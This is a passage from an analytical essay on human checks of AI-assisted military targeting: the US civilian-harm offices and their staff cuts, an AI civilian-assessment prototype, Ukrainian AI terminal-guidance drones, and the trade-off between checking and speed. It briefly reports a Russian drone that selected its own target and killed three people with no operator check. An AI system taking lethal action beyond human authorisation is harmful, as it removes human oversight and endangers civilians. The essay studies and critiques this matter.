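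Noticing the failure is probably harder in a war than in an exercise, where the organisers know what they put in the field. A force could check 100 random detections a week against other evidence. If the error rate is normally 5%, it would expect about five errors, and 15 would be a clear warning. At half an hour per detection, the checks would take 50 hours a week, which one or two analysts could manage. Because the checks need independent evidence, a force that chose the outputs position would still have to pay for some sensors and sources outside the machine.

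Databases also need staff to revisit every entry, including those for buildings nobody has thought about for years. Otherwise, errors like the one at Minab will remain.

### The offices that checked for civilians

The United States built an organisation that did some of this checking, then dismantled most of it. In August 2022, the Pentagon published a plan with 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, and Congress required a permanent centre to support the work. Teams at military commands helped verify that targets were military, drew up lists of sites not to strike, and advised on how many civilians were nearby, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan also called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time.

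The programme had problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the rest. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, whose tasks included preventing mistaken identification of targets.

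In early 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the civilian-protection programme's staff, keeping only a small central office, and closing the programme. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commands chose the smallest cut and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification", but the Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

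Hegseth cut civilian protection staff across the department from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a new database of civilian harm. The central office shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

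Central Command's office for reducing civilian deaths went from 16 people to one by Defense One's count, or from ten to one by Admiral Cooper's. AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that Cooper told senators the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties. NPR's source said commands were paying for analysts out of their own budgets, so the count of posts may overstate the loss.

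A full team of 16 people working 12-hour days for the first 38 days of the Iran war could have checked each of the 13,000 targets once, for about 34 minutes. One person could have spent about two minutes on each. The teams also had other duties, so they would have had less time than this.

Nobody has shown that it would have identified the school. A team that checked the building only in the targeting database would have read the same outdated entry as everyone else. A defence official also told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says more cautiously that if the strike relied on outdated information, earlier safeguards had failed, including the use of several intelligence sources and teams who advised on civilians.

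The Intercept reports that while the centre was losing staff, it was developing a partial replacement, a prototype AI assistant that analyses data on civilians near a target. In an Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97%, which would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. This could be a real gain, and several units have asked for the assistant. But the published account gives no accuracy figures, and the assistant depends on data that people have to collect and correct. Cutting those people saves money at first but later makes the assistant's answers worse.

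Before the cuts, the whole programme cost about $80 million a year, including $7 million for the centre. CSIS reports that the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network in the 2027 budget year. Funding the programme at its old level would add about 3.5% to that request.

In April 2026, a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring 70 full-time posts in the civilian protection program, and the department was still considering the proposal in late August, according to Connecticut Public's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). Joseph Votel, a retired general who supports using AI to select targets, also supported the program's offices. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that their work was meant to inform commanders, not constrict them. A force could sensibly want both the software and the teams, since the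 software finds possible targets and the teams ask what else is at the location.

### When the link is gone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts off the operator's view during the last part of an attack. The pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video, and radio noise can block both the video and the controls. Crews increasingly respond by using terminal guidance, in which a computer on the drone flies the last stretch to a target the pilot has selected.

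Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a pilot's screen, as seen in video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted. Warnings of a lost signal appear several times early in the flight. At 56 seconds, a menu shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 62 seconds, the drone has locked on, the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking", and the drone needs no further input from the pilot.

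The pilot in that video saw the prompt for about six seconds, but had probably watched the scene for longer before that. The evidence was raw but not independent, because the guidance software used the same picture.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones received AI guidance on a large scale from 2025, and larger fixed-wing drones from 2026. The larger drones fly 30 to 200 kilometres. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (RSIS, 2026) counts 130 strikes by drones of this type on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

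On these flights the operator may approve only an area, rather than a particular vehicle. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, and the computer then navigates, recognises military equipment and locks on, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The ministry also says the software compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys. Combining these kinds of evidence is sensible, but the account includes no error rates. Russian crews have begun painting vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the software. If developers respond by training it to accept more unusual-looking vehicles as targets, it may also accept more civilian ones.

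Even with a working link, the software may detect a target that the operator does not see. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko quotes a Ukrainian user who says that you may not see the target yourself, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds.

The table shows what is left to check at each stage.

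| Stage | What the operator has | What the operator can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Recent imagery, other drones' video, reports from troops | Whether civilians use the road, and what limits to set on area and time |
| In flight, with a link | Live video | Whether this vehicle looks military |
| At lock-on | The last clear picture | Whether the mark is on the right object |
| After the link fails | Nothing from the drone | Only what another drone or observer reports, with no way to call off the attack |

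A force that insisted on pilots seeing the target until impact could use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The cable can snap, though, and these drones carry less explosive. A second drone on a separate link could provide a different view of the target from a safer distance, but a warning from it helps only while the attacking drone is still in contact. Some newer interceptors, which attack other drones in the air, leave the operator more control. In *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and can still adjust the thrust or detonate the interceptor while it flies itself.

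Requiring a live link for every strike would prevent some strikes that AI guidance makes possible. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025) that without AI guidance his team could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without a live link, a machine's label is more often enough for a tank than for a supply vehicle, because armies and civilians drive many of the same vans.

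Most crews still seem to want a person involved. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly AI drones manually to the target area, and that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, describes an exception, in which Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. No operator checked that target, so neither kind of screen would have helped.

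### How much time there is to check

Missile defence crews have the least time, sometimes only a minute, and cannot send for new evidence. The force therefore has to set up independent sources of information in advance: a second kind of radar or sensor, working identification equipment and a link to other units. The Patriot crew that shot down the British jet lacked some of this equipment, and more analysts would not have helped them.

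A mobile launcher may stay in one place for half an hour or half a day. Operators can realistically get independent access to it only if a drone is already nearby or the force has kept a spare one free. Fixed sites are much easier to check. Ten analysts working eight hours a day could give 1,000 sites two separate half-hour checks each in about 13 working days, and the planners of the Iran war reportedly had weeks. Before the strike, seven analysts could compare a new image of each site with the old one in one 12-hour shift, spending five minutes per site.

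### Does delay cost lives?

Commanders have a serious argument against waiting, because a launcher that survives another hour may fire again and troops who hold their fire may die. Admiral Cooper said AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and Klare reports that officials value the speed because it keeps Iran from rebuilding what it has lost.

A simple sum shows when this argument succeeds. Let e be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, k the number of civilians each wrong strike would kill, and c the share of wrong targets that the check catches. Let d be the number of deaths a real target causes in each hour it survives, and t the delay in hours. The check saves lives overall if

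c × e × k > (1 − e) × d × t

Suppose that 2% of the targets proposed as launchers are something else, that striking one of these by mistake would kill five people, and that the check catches 60% of mistakes. Each real launcher fires once every six hours and kills one person for every two rockets. For 100 proposed launchers, the check saves six people. A half-hour delay allows about four deaths and a two-hour delay about 16, so the check saves lives overall if it takes less than about 44 minutes. These numbers are invented, and a real check would also wrongly reject some launchers. If the target is a warehouse that threatens nobody in the next day or two, delay causes almost no deaths, and almost any useful check is worth the wait.

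The delay, t, can also be much shorter than the check. If an analyst looks for civilians while others choose the weapon and fuel the aircraft, the strike may not happen any later. Adding analysts also shortens the queue, so some of the deaths that commanders attribute to delay result from having too few analysts.

Critics reply that the United States chose its tempo, since no enemy forced it to strike 1,000 targets on the first day. The White House's list of 13,000 targets includes 1,450 connected with Iran's defence industry. Factories don't fire on anyone, so planners could have left the doubtful ones for a later day. Klare adds that, according to many analysts, the risk of error rises as people have less time to review each target.

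The reply is incomplete because surprise has military value. After the first strikes, officers leave their headquarters and crews move equipment out of known bases, so if a strike is delayed by a day, its target may be empty. But planners know where fixed sites are long before the attack begins, and can check them then. Crews who are under attack, such as Ukraine's and those in missile defence, have much less choice of tempo.

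Checking may also make up for some of the effort it takes. Military officials told the DoD Inspector General that misidentified targets waste munitions and pull staff from their usual duties to respond to the harm. Central Command wrote in a memo quoted by Defense One that the civilian-harm work had improved its precision and accuracy, "making us more lethal". The officers who wrote the memo had reason to put the case strongly because they were trying to save their programme, but they would also have had to wait for the checks themselves.
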